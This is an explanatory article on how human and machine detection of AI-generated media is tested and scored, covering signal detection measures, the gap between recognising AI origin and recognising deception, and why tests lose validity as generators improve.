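# Keeping tests of human and AI deception detection valid as generators improve

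## What these tests ask and how answers are scored

Tests of AI-content detection measure how well people or machines can tell genuine photographs, recordings and texts from ones made by an AI system. Psychologists use them to study perception, and engineers use them to rank detection software. The AI system that made a fake is its generator. Each photograph, recording or text is an item, and the person or machine that classifies it is a judge. A machine judge is also called a detector.

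The fakes in a test come from particular generators at a particular date, so a year or two later the score may no longer reflect how well judges detect the fakes in circulation. How much that matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score, and therefore on what the judges had to do and how the researchers counted their answers.

### One portrait, one answer

*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical test, run online. A cross appears in the middle of the screen for half a second, followed by a single portrait. The participant has ten seconds to answer "real" or "not real". (Other researchers use the labels "human" and "AI" for the same task.) Occasionally a chair or a lamp appears instead of a face, and the participant must not answer. The researchers excluded anyone who got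 fewer than three of these five checks right, because a person who clicks through without looking adds only noise.

Researchers know the true answer for each face because they know where the picture came from. Gray and colleagues took 80 photographs from a collection of portraits on Flickr and 80 synthetic faces from StyleGAN3, a program that generates portraits of people who do not exist. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, drew their real faces from the Chicago Face Database and generated each artificial face to match a particular real one in age range, eye and hair colour and facial structure. They also converted every picture to greyscale and cropped it to the inner face. Without such matching, a judge might do well just by noticing that the fakes were younger or had tidier hair.

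A label's reliability depends on the record of where the image came from. Many test builders reduce the risk of mislabeling by using old images. According to *Deepfakes* (2025), most of the collections that supply "real" images to the well-known test sets date from ten to fifteen years ago. Mixed cases are harder to label. The 100-image set in *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) includes real scenes that AI software on the device had edited. Somebody has to decide whether such a picture counts as real, and a judge who decides differently will lose marks.

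### Pairs and conversations

In a second experiment, Gray and colleagues showed two faces side by side, one real and one synthetic, and asked which was not real. They matched the faces in each pair on apparent gender and ethnicity. When people judge one face at a time, a general tendency to call faces real or fake affects every answer. Showing a pair removes this bias because the judge has to pick one. Judges may still favour the left or right side of the screen, but random placement keeps that habit from systematically raising or lowering their scores. The drawback is that the format tells judges that exactly one of the two faces is fake, which few people scrolling through a feed would know.

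Live conversation is the oldest format, going back to the imitation game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In this format, the judge's questions are part of the test item. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) points out that the judge can adapt the questions to the answers, and the system has to keep seeming human under pressure. "Human or Not?", an online game, gives two strangers two minutes of anonymous chat and then asks each player to judge whether the other is human or an AI, much as a single-portrait test asks about one face. The three-party test is closer to the pair format. An interrogator chats with a human and an AI at the same time, in a split screen, and then names the human. In the version that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran, each round lasted five minutes.

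Researchers can also turn finished conversations into fixed test items. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) uses the longer transcripts from Jones and Bergen's test, arranged in 557 pairs. Each pair contains one dialogue between two people and one between a person and an AI, and the detector has to say which is which.

This benchmark also helps with an ambiguity in the phrase "human versus AI", which can compare items made by people with items made by generators, or human judges with automated detectors. A headline saying that AI has beaten humans could therefore mean that a generator's output passed for human work, which is bad news for anyone worried about fakes, or that a detector picked out fakes better than people did, which is good news. Hager and colleagues' data set includes both comparisons, since human interrogators and machine readers judged the same human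 and AI conversations.

Deshmukh and colleagues compare three kinds of machine judge: commercial detection services, general-purpose AI models asked for a verdict, and detectors that anyone can download. Some return a probability, some a category and some a sentence of prose, so the researchers first have to convert everything to one scale. They also need a rule for systems that decline to answer, because a detector that skips the difficult images will look better than it is if its accuracy is calculated only on the images it attempted.

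### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose two people take the same test of 100 fake and 100 real portraits. Judge A labels 80 of the fakes and 40 of the real portraits as fake. Judge B is less inclined to suspect a fake, and labels 60 of the fakes and 20 of the real portraits as fake.

The hit rate is the share of fakes that a judge calls fake, which is 80% for A and 60% for B. The false-alarm rate is the share of real items that the judge calls fake, which is 40% for A and 20% for B. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. A gets 80 fakes and 60 real faces right, and B gets 60 fakes and 80 real faces right, so both are 70% accurate.

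*You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) counts in the opposite direction. It treats the authentic clip as the thing to find, so its "false positive" is a fake that a viewer accepted as real. Gray and colleagues would count the same answer as a missed fake. A reader who compares false-positive rates across papers without checking the definitions may be comparing opposite errors.

The test must include both kinds of item. If every portrait were fake, a judge who always answered "fake" would score 100% without any skill. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls testing only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake in psychology.

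Even when a test includes both real and fake items, accuracy depends on their proportions. Half the portraits in the example were fakes, and both judges scored 70%. If only 5% of items were fake and the judges' hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 1,000 items would include 50 fakes and 950 real ones. Judge A would catch 40 fakes and clear 570 real items, for an accuracy of 61%. Judge B would catch 30 and clear 760, for an accuracy of 79%. A third judge who always answered "real" without looking would reach 95%.

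The judges' flags look even worse. Judge A flags 420 items, but 380 of them are genuine, so fewer than one in ten of A's flags is correct. About one in seven of B's flags is correct.

A set with mostly fakes instead favors judges who often answer "fake". In VendorBench-100, 79 of the 100 images are fake, so a detector that always answers "fake" has 79% accuracy. On that mixture, Judge A would score 76% and Judge B 64%. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore rank detectors mainly by the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between answers and truth that is zero for a judge who always gives the same answer.

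### Separating skill from suspicion

Judges A and B differ, but not necessarily in skill. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s, can separate a judge's skill from a tendency to favor one answer. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas.

The theory assumes that every item gives the judge some impression of fakeness. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, since some real portraits look odd and some fakes look fine. Plotted by strength, the impressions form two bell curves, with the curve for fakes further to the right. The judge picks a cut-off and answers "fake" to anything beyond it. A suspicious judge sets the cut-off low, which raises both hits and false alarms. Only a wider gap between the curves can raise hits while lowering false alarms.

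Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d' of zero means the judge cannot tell fakes from real items. A negative value means the judge called a larger share of the real items fake than of the fakes, which can happen by chance or because the fakes look more real than the real items.

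The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

With this coding, a negative c means a bias towards answering "fake" and a positive c means a bias towards answering "real". Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses these meanings.

For Judge A, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d' is about 1.10 and c is about −0.29. For Judge B, the corresponding z values are 0.253 and −0.842, so d' is again about 1.10, but c is about +0.29.

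| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 20% |
| d' | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| c | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| Accuracy, 50% fakes | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy, 5% fakes | 61% | 79% |
| Accuracy, 79% fakes | 76% | 64% |

On this account, the two are equally good at telling real items from fake ones and differ only in how readily they suspect a fake. They tied on the balanced test because their biases are equal and opposite. But accuracy can mislead even when half the items are fake. In Wixted's example from a memory test, one person has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and another has 98% hits and 50% false alarms. Their accuracies are 84% and 74%, yet both have a d' of about 2.

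The d' calculation assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. If they are not, d' will shift with the judge's leaning toward one answer, though it is meant to be independent of that leaning. Plain yes-or-no answers are not enough to check this assumption. The calculation also fails when the hit rate is 100% or the false-alarm rate is zero, because neither has a finite z. A good detector could easily produce no false alarms on the 21 real images in VendorBench-100. A common remedy replaces a rate of zero with half an error divided by the number of items, but d' then depends partly on the size of the test.

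Many detectors give a number between 0 and 1, and people can rate their confidence on a scale. With graded answers like these, researchers can move the cut-off from one end of the scale to the other and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each step. The area under the resulting curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher fakeness score than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

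AUC also equals the share of pairs the same judge should get right. If the assumptions behind d' hold, Judges A and B both have an AUC of about 0.78, so each should pick the fake from a pair 78% of the time, even though they get only 70% of single portraits right. Raw percentages from the two formats are therefore not directly comparable.

AUC does not take into account where a detector's threshold is set. A company that installs a detector gets it with a threshold already chosen, and if that threshold is badly placed, the detector may rank images very well and still make poor decisions. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore score each detector's decisions at a threshold of 0.5 as well as its AUC.

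### What people want to conclude

A correctly calculated d' can still be poor evidence for the claim it is used to support. Testing specialists treat this as a question of validity. Their main reference work in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations publish jointly; NCME's *Testing Standards* gives its history. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. Validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, so calling a test itself "valid" is, strictly speaking, a mistake. For example, a mathematics test can be good evidence for placing pupils in next year's course but poor evidence about their teachers.

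A test can fail to support a conclusion because it covers too little, as when someone generalizes about AI images from portraits by one generator. It can also fail because something irrelevant affected the score, such as a difference in file size between the real and fake pictures.

Perhaps the most common conclusion people draw from these tests is about whether they can protect themselves. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones concludes from the Turing test that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human. Participants knew that one of their two partners was a machine and had five minutes to work out which. People who fail under those conditions are unlikely to do better without a warning. It is harder to conclude from a good score that people can protect themselves, because a forewarned judge's score is little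 evidence of how the same person would do when reading messages on a busy morning.

Software buyers want to know whether a detector is fit for use, which depends on the share of fakes in their material, the threshold, and what happens to flagged items. Judge A's 380 false alarms in 1,000 items might be tolerable if a person reviews each one, which is expensive, but would not be if the system deleted the flagged items automatically.

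The claim that machines outperform people depends on both having done the same task, and in Inverse Turing Bench the tasks were not quite the same. The human interrogators had to invent questions, type them and follow two chats under time pressure, whereas the machine detectors received the finished transcripts. But the detectors could not ask follow-up questions, so it is not obvious which group had the advantage.

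Finally, researchers and journalists use scores to argue that a generator has become more deceptive. Suppose that people caught 80% of one year's fakes and 60% of the next year's. The fakes may have improved, or people may have grown less suspicious. Judge A and Judge B differ by the same amount, even though their sensitivity is identical. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right without the false-alarm rate. The word "deceptive" also needs care. Jones describes the Turing test as "a game about lying for the models", and having a chatbot pose as a student is an attempt to mislead somebody. But a synthetic portrait in a laboratory test is not part of any lie. A judge who spots it has detected where it came from, which may or may not take the same skill as detecting a deception.

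## Whether recognising AI output is the same as recognising deception

Origin detection means determining whether an AI system made an item, rather than a person or camera. Deception detection means determining whether someone is using an item to make others believe something false. Honest people and liars both use cameras and AI, so an item's origin does not establish whether someone is using it to deceive.

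| | Honest use | Deceptive use |
|---|---|---|
| Made by a person or camera | An eyewitness report; a news photograph with an accurate caption | A human lie; an old photograph posing as a new one |
| Made by AI | A labelled illustration; a faithful machine translation | An invented news story; a cloned voice asking a relative for money |

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, object that most studies ask human judges for a single verdict of "real" or "fake". On such a test, the correct answer for a machine-written paraphrase of a true story is "fake", even though the paraphrase is not misinformation.

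Deception is also different from error. Someone who passes on a false flood warning in good faith is wrong but isn't lying. Experimenters can rarely establish motives, so many ask judges whether an item is true. This is a reasonable substitute as long as everyone remembers that it tests whether judges can detect falsehood, not deception.

### Cases that are hard to place

If someone posts a genuine photograph of a ten-year-old flood and says it was taken this morning, the post is deceptive even though the photograph is real. A detector that receives only the image file cannot detect this, because the false claim is in the caption. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) found that this was the most common kind of visual misinformation on X. They collected posts that volunteers in Community Notes, the platform's fact-checking programme, had marked as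 misleading between January 2021 and January 2026. Of about 66,000 image cases, 60% involved genuine pictures in a misleading context, 23% edited pictures and 16% AI-generated ones. Of about 86,000 video cases, 76% involved genuine footage and 13% AI-generated footage. A perfect AI detector would therefore not have flagged most of these posts. Keyword searches and an AI model assigned the categories, and hand checks of 600 cases agreed with them 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the category. The AI share was rising, so the five-year averages probably understate the current share.

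In the opposite case, a magazine prints an AI-generated picture of a dinosaur with a caption explaining how it was made. An origin detector that flags the picture is right, even though the magazine has deceived nobody. If a reader then crops out the caption and posts the picture as a photograph of a museum model, that reader is deceiving people. The same item can therefore be honest or deceptive, depending on how someone uses it.

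A true statement in a cloned voice may or may not be deceptive. For example, a recording in a mayor's cloned voice might give the correct opening hours of polling stations. If the mayor never agreed to it, listeners learn the right hours but form a false belief about who is speaking. If she has lost her voice to illness and uses the clone to speak for herself, there is little deception of any kind. Test designers who include such an item have to specify which false belief they are asking about.

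The last case is a truthful letter that the sender has polished with AI, so its origin is mixed but its use is honest. *CrisisFake* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written social media posts about disasters, gives the example of a genuine victim who uses a chatbot to translate a message or correct its grammar. A relief agency that discarded everything an AI detector flagged could lose that call for help and still let through a false rumour typed by a person. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, likewise see little need for a notice on every message written with autocorrection or machine translation. But polish can mislead a reader who treats the letter as a sample of the sender's own writing, as an employer might.

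### The argument from artifacts

A generator artifact is a flaw or regularity that a generator leaves in its output, such as a malformed hand or a favourite word. Artifacts are the basis of a simple argument against reading origin scores as deception scores:

1. People read the test score as a measure of deception detection.
2. Judges who score well do so by noticing generator artifacts.
3. The artifacts come from the tool, and they appear whether or not its user is honest.
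4. Success on the test therefore need not carry over to deceit that lacks the artifacts.

The argument does not affect a researcher who claims only that people can recognise StyleGAN3 portraits. It also allows that the same person may be good at recognising both AI output and deception. Whether judges rely on artifacts is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between tests, since some judges may notice that a story is implausible and ignore how it is written.

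Experimental evidence that the artifacts in AI output come from the tool predates ChatGPT. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that people write differently when they lie, whereas a language model writes in much the same style whatever its user intends. They had Grover, a language model trained on news, answer questions about CNN articles, and labelled each answer true or false by hand. A responsible user would publish only the true answers and an attacker only the false ones. A detector could find a single machine-written sentence in a human-written article with high accuracy, but when the researchers trained it to tell the attacker's articles from the responsible user's, it was right 71% of the time.

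That is better than guessing, so the false answers were detectable to some extent, perhaps because they fitted the surrounding article less well. Falsehoods were harder to detect when the attacker made only small changes to human writing. Schuster and colleagues added or removed words like "not" in *New York Times* articles to reverse the meaning of some statements. The detector was right 53% of the time with two changes per article, and 65% with six or ten.

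### When a test pairs AI with deceit

A judge who cannot detect deception can still score well on a test where AI made every deceptive item and humans made every honest one. Suppose the judge flags 80% of AI items and 20% of human items as deceptive, regardless of whether they are. On this test, the judge flags 80% of the deceptive items and 20% of the honest ones, which gives a d' of about 1.68 and, with equal numbers of each, an accuracy of 80%.

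Now suppose that half of the deceptive items and half of the honest items are AI-made. In both classes, the judge flags 80% of the AI-made items and 20% of the others, or 50% overall. The judge's d' for detecting deception is therefore zero, which is chance performance, even though the judge recognizes AI as well as before.

More generally, let p be the share of deceptive items that are AI-made and q the share of honest items that are AI-made. Then:

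share of deceptive items flagged − share of honest items flagged = (0.80 − 0.20) × (p − q)

So an origin detector helps find deceit only to the extent that liars use AI more than honest people do. If 16% of misleading images are AI-made, which is the figure for X, and we guess that 5% of honest images are, the judge would flag about 30% of the misleading images and 23% of the honest ones. If AI ever became more common in honest material than in deceptive material, the judge would flag honest items more often than deceptive ones.

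In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained several language models to separate true news from false. The training set contained true articles by people, false articles by people and false articles by ChatGPT, so every AI-written article in it was false. One detector, RoBERTa-Large, reached 85% overall accuracy on a test with the same three kinds of article, and 99.9% on ChatGPT's fakes. The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. The detector called 76% of these paraphrases fake, compared with 19% of the true articles by people.

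This detector did more than recognize AI text, since it caught 78% of the false articles that people had written. But a buyer could not have learned from its original 85% result that it would do badly on truthful paraphrases, because the test contained none. Adding AI paraphrases of true news to the training material raised the detector's accuracy on truthful paraphrases from 24% to 91%, and on human-written fakes from 78% to 84%. All the AI text came from ChatGPT, so these gains may not extend to other generators.

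### When the false origin is the lie

Impersonation is the best objection to the argument from artifacts. When a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as someone's daughter, the voice's false origin is the deception, so a judge who recognizes the voice as synthetic has detected the deception. Schuster and colleagues accept that analyzing writing style can guard against impersonation, even though it fails against false news.

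The objection justifies tests of origin detection when their users care about origin itself, because the tests then measure roughly the right thing. A court may want to know whether a photograph records a real event, a voter whether a politician really gave a speech, and a teacher whether a pupil wrote an essay. The objection does not justify using these tests for a platform that wants to remove false news, or for a researcher who wants to know how gullible people are in general.

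*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest set of experiments on political impersonation, five experiments with 2,215 participants. In the first, 501 people judged 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated. They were right 57% of the time with only a transcript, 64% with silent video, 81% with sound, and 86% with video and sound together. Another 41,313 people who found the experiment online were right 43% of the time on transcripts and 83% on video with sound. Participants identified the fakes mainly by how the speaker looked and sounded, and got little help from the invented words.

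The fabricated speeches in that experiment used a voice actor. In a later experiment, Groh and colleagues also made versions with text-to-speech software trained on the presidents' voices. Participants recognized 83% of the deepfakes with the actor's voice and 72% of those with the synthetic voice. The deception was the same in both versions, since each falsely presented the speech as one the president had given, but participants became worse at detecting it because the tool had improved.

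Impersonators can also work without AI. In another of the experiments, a voice actor re-recorded 16 real speeches, so there was no AI voice for a detector to find. The 206 participants had to tell the actor from the president, and they were right about 80% of the time, whether they heard the voice alone or matched to the genuine footage.

Fake reviews are a less clear case. In *I Slept Like a Baby*, Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023) call ChatGPT's hotel reviews "inherently deceptive" because ChatGPT cannot have stayed in a hotel. They compared 400 of its reviews with 400 genuine ones from TripAdvisor and 400 that people made up on request. Software estimated thirteen traits of the supposed writer from each review, including age, empathy and extraversion, and a classifier used these estimates to separate the three groups.

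| Comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| AI reviews and honest human reviews | 0.966 |
| AI reviews and human lies | 0.925 |
| Honest human reviews and human lies | 0.678 |

The classifier that scored 0.966 at separating deceptive AI reviews from truthful human ones seems to have been recognizing ChatGPT rather than deception. It did almost as well at separating AI reviews from human lies, where both sides are deceptive, and much worse at separating honest human reviews from dishonest ones. Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson (2023), in *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text*, had already compared ChatGPT's hotel reviews with honest and dishonest human ones. According to Giorgi and colleagues, the AI reviews in that comparison were more emotional and less descriptive than the human lies.

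Whether an AI-written review is "inherently deceptive" also depends on what the user supplies. Giorgi and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a positive review of a named hotel and gave it no experience to report. A guest who had ChatGPT write up her own notes could post an honest review. A test that treated all AI-written reviews as lies would wrongly classify hers as deceptive.

The same problem arises with online profiles. Jakesch and colleagues asked 4,600 people to judge self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites. In the main experiments, participants correctly identified the source 50% to 52% of the time, and neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback made much difference. Readers of a dating profile judge a stranger partly by tone and skill with words, so an AI-written profile can mislead them even if every fact in it is true, though a person who invents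 a career in her own words misleads them more.

### How well people detect human lies

Without artifacts, judges have to rely on other signs of lying. Psychologists have studied this for decades by having some people lie and others tell the truth, then asking strangers who is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. It excluded studies in which the judges had training, lie-detecting equipment or prior acquaintance with the speaker.

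On average the judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly classified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so they leaned towards believing people. With lies as the target, the hit rate is 47% and the false-alarm rate 39%, giving a d' of about 0.20 and a criterion of about +0.18. These figures are rough because they come from averages across many experiments. Still, the d' is only about an eighth of what the imaginary AI-spotter achieved on the test that paired AI with deceit.

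The experiments are an imperfect baseline. Bond and DePaulo note that researchers often study small white lies, which give the speaker little reason to look anxious. Most experiments also use equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the effects of this convention by reanalysing the same data. If only a tenth of the statements were lies and judges judged each kind of statement as they do now, their overall accuracy would rise to about 60% without any gain in skill.

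People might be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because lies produce few reliable signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations in meta-analyses. It found, for example, that judges strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence. Generator artifacts are much easier to work with, because once researchers have found one, they can improve judges' scores by pointing it out, at least until the generator changes. But there is no reason to expect that practice in spotting malformed hands in AI images helps anyone catch a fluent human liar.

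### Asking both questions about the same items

The most direct way to separate the two skills is to vary truth and origin independently and ask judges about both. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, did this with 220 tweets on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Twitter users wrote half of the tweets, and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, wrote the other half. Each half had equal numbers of true and false tweets. The researchers analysed answers from 697 people. The last column below converts the origin scores into the share of tweets that people attributed to AI.

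| Tweet | Truth judged correctly | Origin judged correctly | Answered "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, by a person | 72% | 67% | 33% |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% | 34% | 34% |
| False, by a person | 92% | 60% | 40% |
| False, by GPT-3 | 89% | 40% | 40% |

Participants were good at telling false tweets from true ones but no better than chance at telling GPT-3's tweets from human ones. They called 91% of false tweets and 22% of true ones false, a d' of about 2.1. They attributed 37% of GPT-3's tweets and 37% of the human tweets to AI, a d' of zero. They seem to have noticed this difference, since their average confidence in recognizing disinformation rose during the survey from 3.05 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, while their confidence in recognizing AI text fell from about 2.7 to 1.7.

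The high truth scores do not mean that these people were better at catching lies than Bond and DePaulo's judges. Anyone who knows that the Earth is round can reject a tweet that denies it without studying the wording, but a judge deciding whether a stranger really enjoyed a film has no such knowledge. Schuster and colleagues also found that access to outside sources could help people identify machine-generated misinformation, and such checking works on human lies too.

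Participants in Spitale and colleagues' study used truth as a clue to origin. They answered "AI" for 40% of false tweets and about a third of true ones, whether GPT-3 or a person had written them. This habit could distort a test of origin detection. If the researchers had used only false tweets by GPT-3 and true tweets by people, the hit rate would have been 40% and the false-alarm rate 33%, giving a d' of about 0.19. Participants would have seemed somewhat able to recognize AI text when they were not. With true tweets by GPT-3 and false tweets by people, d' would have been about −0.16.

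*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports a larger difference in the same direction with newer models, including GPT-4o. Participants identified 58.6% of false AI-written items as machine-made, but 44.6% of truthful ones. These figures cover AI text alone, so they show only which items people tend to suspect of being machine-made.

Loth and colleagues had participants rate source and authenticity on separate sliders from 0 to 100, and found almost no difference between the source ratings of human and machine text. The separate sliders are worth copying, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks because about 98% of the news fragments were machine-made, leaving few human ones for comparison. The reported counts are also inconsistent. The paper states that 1,054 people each judged at least five fragments, which would give more than 5,000 judgments, but it reports 2,318.

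*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) likewise finds that people judge a text's source separately from its content. If so, teaching people to recognize AI text may do little to protect them from false medical advice unless they also learn to evaluate the advice. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, similarly argues that readers of scientific papers have to check the methods and results in the same way whether a person or a machine wrote them up.

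## How newer generators make old fakes unrepresentative

A test goes stale when it loses validity because something outside it has changed. New generators are the most obvious cause, but genuine material, including human writing, changes too.

### The hit rate as a weighted average

Most tests mix fakes from several generators. The judge's hit rate on the whole test is the average of the hit rates on each generator's output, weighted by how many of the fakes each generator supplied:

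H = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here w₁ is the first generator's share of the fakes and h₁ is the proportion of its fakes that the judge catches. The shares add up to 1. The same formula gives the judge's hit rate on the fakes in circulation, but with different shares, so the test misstates that rate by

(w₁ − v₁)h₁ + (w₂ − v₂)h₂ + … + (wₙ − vₙ)hₙ

where v₁ is the first generator's share of the fakes in circulation. The error disappears if the shares match. It also disappears if the judge catches every generator's output equally often, in which case even a very old test gives the right hit rate.

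People catch some generators' fakes more often than others'. In *OPENFAKE*, Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues (2025) showed each of 100 people 12 real photographs and 12 synthetic images, two from each of six generators. The generators worked from an AI model's descriptions of the real photographs, so the real and fake images covered the same subjects.

| Source of the image | Released | Judged fake |
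|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 87.9% |
| Grok 2 | 2024 | 81.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 70.9% |
| Flux.1-dev | 2024 | 68.9% |
| GPT Image 1 | 2025 | 68.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 2024 | 49.0% |
| Real photographs | – | 28.2% |

Suppose 90% of the fakes in a test come from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 10% from Imagen 3. These judges would catch 0.9 × 87.9% + 0.1 × 49.0% = 84% of the fakes. With the proportions reversed, they would catch 53%. Their false-alarm rate is 28% in both cases, so d' drops from about 1.57 to 0.65 even though the judges haven't changed.

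A falling overall score can even hide an improvement in people's ability to spot fakes. If practice raised the same people's hit rate by five percentage points on each generator while the mix of fakes shifted from 90/10 to 10/90, their overall hit rate would still fall from 84% to 58%.

People did slightly better than chance on Imagen 3 images, although Livernoche and colleagues describe the result as equivalent to random guessing. People called 49% of the Imagen 3 images fake but only 28% of real photographs, whereas guessing would give the same rate for both. The difference corresponds to a d' of about 0.55. On an equal mix of Imagen 3 images and real photographs, they would be right about 60% of the time.

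A generator's release year is a poor guide to how hard its images are to detect. GPT Image 1 was the newest of the six, and people caught its images about as often as those from Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Detection rates for the four generators from 2024 ranged from 49% to 81%. Each rate is based on about 200 answers, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, but the gap between Grok 2 and Imagen 3 is much too large for that.

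Difficulty also depends on who is judging. Livernoche and colleagues tested the same images on a detector trained on GenImage, a collection whose newest generator dates from 2023. It caught 63% of the Imagen 3 images, which people found hardest, and only 21% of the Grok 2 images, which people found easy. In a larger test, it caught 9% of images from Midjourney 6 and 95% of those from its successor, Midjourney 7. Each h in the formula therefore applies to one generator and one judge. A ranking of generators by how difficult they are for people may be useless for software.

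In principle, a researcher could update an old test's results by reweighting the hit rate for each generator to match today's mix of fakes. But that mix is hard to establish when so many fakes go unrecognised, and a generator released after the test has no hit rate to reweight. Even for the older generators, the result would be approximate, because people who want to deceive can pick the best of twenty attempts, and the hit rate on those images may be well below the rate on a random sample.

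### Why a pooled figure has no clear date

Reviews of human performance average results across studies as well as generators. The most comprehensive, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), covers 56 papers. An earlier version, *As good as chance*, reports 86,155 participants and the following pooled accuracies.

| Medium | Accuracy | 95% interval | Results pooled |
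|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

The 55.5% figure combines results on fakes from several years, so it doesn't estimate how well people could detect fakes in 2024, when Diel and colleagues searched for papers. The experiments were older than the papers, and the fakes could be older still, because researchers can use generators that are several years old. A meta-analysis also normally gives more weight to more precise studies, whereas an estimate for a particular year would need to weight each generator by its share of that year's fakes. The pooled figure therefore reflects a mix of fakes that didn't exist outside the literature in any year.

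The intervals are also consistent with more than one conclusion. Diel and colleagues conclude that people perform at chance, because all five intervals include 50%. But the overall interval also includes 60%, and the one for audio runs from well below chance to well above it. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces and got almost the same number, 56.1%, but concluded that people are better than chance. They also found large differences between studies, and publication year and deepfake type were among the variables that affected the results.

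Publication adds a further delay. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review by Somoray, Miller and Holmes, came out in 2025 but covers studies only up to December 2023. None of those studies can have used GPT Image 1, which did not exist yet. Reviews like these are good for questions that depend less on the date, such as whether training helps. Readers would learn more about how well people detect this year's fakes from one small experiment that names its generators.

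### Old detectors on later fakes

The effect of time is hard to show with people, because they learn about AI images between studies. A detector is easier to hold constant, since researchers can run the same program on fakes from any year.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. Much of the material came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service whose first users were journalists and fact-checkers. Seven labellers traced items to their sources where they could, looked for signs of manipulation, and dropped any they could not classify. The researchers then ran nine freely available detectors, three for each medium, on this material and on test sets from the detectors' original papers.

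The detectors' AUC was lower on the 2024 material by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images in relative terms, though the AUCs that Chandra and colleagues list for individual video detectors imply a fall nearer 41%. These percentages can understate how much worse the detectors became, because a detector whose AUC falls by half from a perfect 1.00 is only guessing. The three audio detectors averaged almost 1.00 on their original test set and 0.51 on the 2024 material.

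New generators are only part of the explanation, because the study measured the combined effect of the differences between academic test sets and social media. People tend to submit items that they cannot judge, so the collection is probably harder than a random sample of fakes. It also includes 52 languages, background music, and videos in which only some of the faces are fake. Music alone was associated with an 18% drop in the audio detectors' accuracy, even after Chandra and colleagues had trained them further.

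The collection of misleading posts from X comes closer to isolating the effect of time, because all the images come from one platform. Chrysidis and colleagues combined 10,866 AI-generated images posted between 2023 and 2025 with an equal number of genuine but miscaptioned images from the same years. They then tested three dedicated detectors and three general-purpose AI models on the images without further training.

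All six judges caught a smaller share of the later fakes. Among the dedicated detectors, RINE's hit rate fell from 75% in early 2023 to 39% in late 2025, and BFree's fell from 71% to 42%. The general-purpose models declined less, with Gemma 3 falling from 82% to 62% and Grok 4.1 Fast from 61% to 46%. False-alarm rates stayed roughly level, so the judges had become less sensitive, not just more likely to answer "real". With RINE's overall false-alarm rate of 31% applied to both periods, its d' fell from about 1.17 to 0.24.

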